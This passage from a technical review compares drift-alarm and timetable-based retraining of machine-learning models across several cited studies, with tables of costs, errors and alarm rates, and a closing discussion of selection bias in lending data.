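| Flight delays | 3.23 | 2.64 | 2.41 | 2.29 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Game reviews | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.326 | 0.319 |
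| Wildlife photographs | 4.43 | 3.74 | 3.75 | 3.05 |

Retraining on a timetable cost less than retraining on alarms from KSWIN, a detector based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, on all five real datasets, although the difference for Yelp reviews was tiny. KSWIN cost less on two artificial datasets. ADWIN, used here to test the distribution of outcomes, was slightly cheaper than the timetable on every dataset except flight delays. The choice of detector therefore mattered more than the choice between an alarm and a timetable.

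Neither kind of alarm accounts for the cost of retraining. On the electricity data, the best schedule in hindsight had no retrainings when α was 0.9 and an average of 5.6 when α was 0.1. ADWIN averaged one in both cases. Regol and colleagues' forecasting method predicts the future errors of the current model and of possible replacements, and retrains if that lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost. It averaged 0.1 retrainings when α was 0.9 and 2.5 when α was 0.1.

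The fitted timetable is one version of cost-aware retraining (CARA), a method from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023). It uses past data to find the interval with the lowest combined cost of retraining and stale predictions. In one experiment, the best interval grew from 2 batches of data to 10 as retraining became more expensive. Two other versions retrain when the estimated cost of a stale model passes a threshold, and both cost less than the timetable on four of the five real datasets.

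In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli and Ji (2026) trained a policy to choose between updating a model and waiting. On flight delays, the policy updated the model in 1.6% of periods and had an F1 score of 0.207. Updating on a timetable, in 10% of periods, scored 0.172, and updating on a drift alarm scored 0.155. These results are weak evidence about when to retrain, because the model was hardly better than chance. About 17.5% of flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would have given an F1 score of 0.30.

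### A score that combines several drift measures

Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, add up six signals:

score = w₁ · D + w₂ · KL + w₃ · PSI + w₄ · MMD + w₅ · |change in accuracy| + w₆ · |change in F1|.

Katalay and colleagues simulated drift on seven datasets to compare retraining on a timetable with a system that retrains when a score exceeds a threshold. The score uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the multivariate measure that Rabanser and colleagues tested on images.

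| Policy | Average accuracy | Retrainings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.69 | 0 | 55 |
| Timetable | 0.75 | 3 | 161 |
| Combined score | 0.75 | 1.4 | 108 |

The saving comes almost entirely from retraining fewer times. Each retraining added about 35 to the timetable's cost, so a timetable with one or two retrainings would have cost roughly as much as the combined score. Katalay and colleagues did not test whether such a timetable would also have kept the accuracy at 0.75.

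The formula has some weaknesses too. The PSI already contains the KL divergence, so the score counts much of the same change twice. An empty bin can make either measure infinite and trigger retraining regardless of the other signals. Because the formula uses absolute values, an improvement in accuracy raises the score as much as an equal decline.

### A KL alarm and daily retraining

In *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, Shikhman (2026) used KL divergence alone to trigger retraining. The system estimates smooth densities for the current and reference inputs, calculates the divergence between them, and tracks its moving average and standard deviation. It retrains when the divergence is more than two standard deviations above the average, and then replaces the reference. Shikhman compared this method with a logistic regression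 retrained at every step, using log loss (lower is better).

| Data | Log loss, retraining at every step | Log loss, KL alarm | Steps with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drift | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15.0% |
| US share-index fund | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

In the first three rows, retraining on an alarm did almost as well as constant retraining. But in the share-price test, both models did worse than a forecast of 50% every day, which has a log loss of 0.693, so that test can't show whether the alarm kept a useful model up to date.

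Shikhman did not run a sparser timetable, so the results don't separate the effect of timing retraining well from the effect of retraining less often. This is a serious gap because many of the alarms could have been chance fluctuations. A normally distributed statistic lies more than two standard deviations above its average 2.3% of the time, close to the alarm rates on all three real datasets. The policy could therefore have worked much like a timetable with random dates.

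Shikhman attributes the failure on the ECG data to changes in how the heartbeat measurements related to the normal and abnormal labels. Differences between patients could hide such changes in the overall distribution of inputs. Retraining at only 1.5% of steps may also have been too rare for this task, whatever the timing.

### DriftGuard's vote of four detectors

*DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) presents a system for sales forecasts that signals drift when at least three of its four detectors agree. One detector compares recent forecast errors with normal ones, two look for unusual patterns and lasting shifts in the errors, and the fourth applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the PSI to the inputs. Because only the fourth checks the inputs, a change in them can't trigger retraining unless it also affects the errors.

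After an alarm, the system retrains only the worst-affected 15–20% of models. Alam and colleagues tested it on Walmart sales data after adding artificial changes to the data for a fifth of the products. It detected 97.8% of the changes, after 4.2 days on average. The forecast error rose from 4.8% to 19.2% of sales, then fell to 5.7% after retraining. The system raised a false alarm about once a month.

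They report a return of up to 417 times the computing cost, but this figure comes from an assumed cost model and a comparison with leaving the drift unrepaired. They criticise retraining every three to six months but did not test it. By their figures, unrepaired drift costs $4.1 million a year. Quarterly retraining would leave drift unrepaired for 6.5 weeks on average, at a cost of about $510,000, while the alarm's delay of 4.2 days would cost about $47,000. The alarm would therefore save roughly $460,000 per change compared with a timetable, about an eighth of the $3.7 million saving they report.

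### How often a timetable should run

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, compared nine retraining timetables against never retraining, but did not test retraining on an alarm. They simulated five years of predictions using data from 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital from 2018 to 2024.

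| Measure | Retrained weekly | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.843 | 0.822 |
| Brier score | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Calibration intercept (ideally 0) | 0.034 | 0.321 |
| Average error in daily bed forecast | 2.6 beds | 7.7 beds |

With a calibration slope of 1, an intercept of 0.321 means the true odds of admission were about 1.4 times the predicted odds. Recalibration might have corrected much of this error, but the study did not test it separately.

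Monthly retraining gave an average error of 2.7 beds, not significantly worse than weekly retraining, and needed only a quarter of the computing. Retraining less often than monthly was significantly worse, but the error did not rise steadily with the interval. It was 4.1 beds with yearly retraining and 3.9 with retraining every two years. When changes are large and rare, how well a timetable works can depend on whether a retraining date happens to fall soon after a change.

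A full retraining took about five minutes, so saving computing costs would hardly justify building an alarm, but validation and approval could still make each update expensive. For future work, Williams and colleagues suggest retraining when the bed error passes a threshold, and possibly at least once a month.

Other models need far fewer updates. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that retraining retailers' forecasting models less often did not significantly reduce accuracy. In one setting, the average cost fell from $250,000 with continuous retraining to $15,000 with the least frequent timetable. A team that compares alarm-triggered retraining only with very frequent retraining may credit the alarm with savings that a less frequent timetable would also deliver.

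### Planned dates that an alarm can bring forward

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes one retraining policy based only on alarms and another that combines alarms with planned dates. Both use a type of e-process. For each new case, the method ranks the prediction error among those so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The e-process grows when errors keep ranking near one end, and it triggers an alarm when it reaches 100.

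The e-process shrinks during long periods without drift, which would delay later alarms. Vovk and colleagues therefore also track how much it has grown since earlier points, as a CUSUM chart does.

Under the policy based only on alarms, the user chooses how many cases a model should last on average if nothing changes. In simulations with a target of one million cases, the average was 1.1 million. But a quarter of the models lasted less than 320,000 cases and another quarter more than 1.56 million, which makes retraining hard to plan. The combined policy sets the retraining date in advance and brings it forward only after strong evidence of a change. The probability of a false alarm before the planned date is at most 3%.

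Vovk and colleagues tested the alarms by giving red wines to a model that predicts the quality of white wines. An alarm that used only the inputs went off after a median of 29 red wines. Alarms based on whether predictions were too high or too low took 55 to 156, depending on the model. But the input alarm would also respond to changes that the model can handle. The researchers did not measure whether retraining on either kind of alarm leads to better predictions than retraining on a timetable.

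### Too little new data

Soon after an alarm, few cases from the new conditions are available for retraining. A bank that receives 500 loan outcomes a week, with a default rate of 6%, would have 90 defaults after three weeks. A model with 30 inputs could easily fit chance patterns in so few defaults. Adding older loans reduces this risk but partly fits the model to the old conditions.

D'Elia, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Drift Mitigation in Low-Cost Air Quality Monitoring Networks*, examined whether to retrain on an alarm or on a timetable for three nitrogen dioxide sensors near Naples. A model converts each sensor's electrical signals into a gas concentration. An alarm goes off to signal that an update is due when the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D for temperature or gas concentration exceeds 0.3, which for a normal distribution means a shift in the mean of about 0.8 standard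 deviations. The alarm went off near the end of the fourth week.

Sensors updated with data from the week before the alarm met the European accuracy limit in only two of six later weekly checks, over a limited range of concentrations. Those updated with data from the week of the alarm, which included both old and new conditions, met it in eight of nine. Waiting for a full week of new data would have left the sensors inaccurate until then. The study is small, and D'Elia and colleagues did not compare updating on an alarm with updating on a timetable.

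Vovk and colleagues suggest choosing the training data by running their test backwards, starting with the newest cases and adding older ones until it detects a change. The team would then train on all the cases after that point. Vovk and colleagues did not test this idea.

Repeated alarms make the shortage worse if each one discards what the model has learned. Vaquet and Hinder studied this with four artificial benchmarks, each with 500 streams of 1,000 cases and one abrupt change in P(Y|X). Three types of model updated continuously, and an alarm from KSWIN, ADWIN or a third detector, FHDDM, reset the model completely. They compared these resets with continuous updating alone, and did not test retraining on a timetable.

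Alarms clearly helped on the benchmark with the most severe drift, where the labels flipped. On a benchmark with mild drift, even a perfect detector did about as well as no detector, and streams with a correct alarm from a real detector had higher error rates. Error was higher with more false alarms in 26 of the 36 combinations of benchmark, model and detector, and lower in two. It was also higher with more correct alarms, those near the true change, in 12 of the 29 combinations that Vaquet and Hinder could test.

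Retraining on a timetable can also discard useful information the model has learned. Dasari's model, updated after every loan outcome, was 71.5% accurate without full retraining and 70.2% accurate when it was also retrained on a timetable. Dasari attributes the difference to the small set of recent loans used for each retraining. Across all datasets, no retraining policy brought a practically significant improvement over continuous updates alone. That result applies to a simple linear model that received outcomes immediately.

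### Data shaped by the model's own decisions

A retrained model learns from outcomes that the old model helped to select. If a bank's model wrongly rates self-employed applicants as too risky, the bank rejects them and never learns that they would have repaid. The bank can't correct this mistake by retraining the model, however often it does so.

Selection can also make a group look safer than it is. Suppose half of the low-income applicants have savings and default at 6%, while the others default at 20%. The model has no data on savings, but loan officers ask about them and lend only to applicants who have some. A model retrained on these loans will predict 6% for all low-income applicants, although the true average is 13%. If the bank then stops asking about savings and relies on the model, it will have more than twice as many defaults in this group as predicted.

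After retraining, the bank may accept different applicants, which would shift the distribution of granted loans even if the applications stay the same. A monitor that compares granted loans could then raise an alarm because of the bank's own decisions and trigger another retraining. Monitoring all applications avoids this.

Lending to a random sample of normally rejected applicants would help correct the training data as well as monitor errors. Twenty such loans a week would provide about 1,000 outcomes a year, enough to measure a 13% default rate to within about two percentage points and to check whether a retrained model is accurate for applicants the previous model would have rejected.
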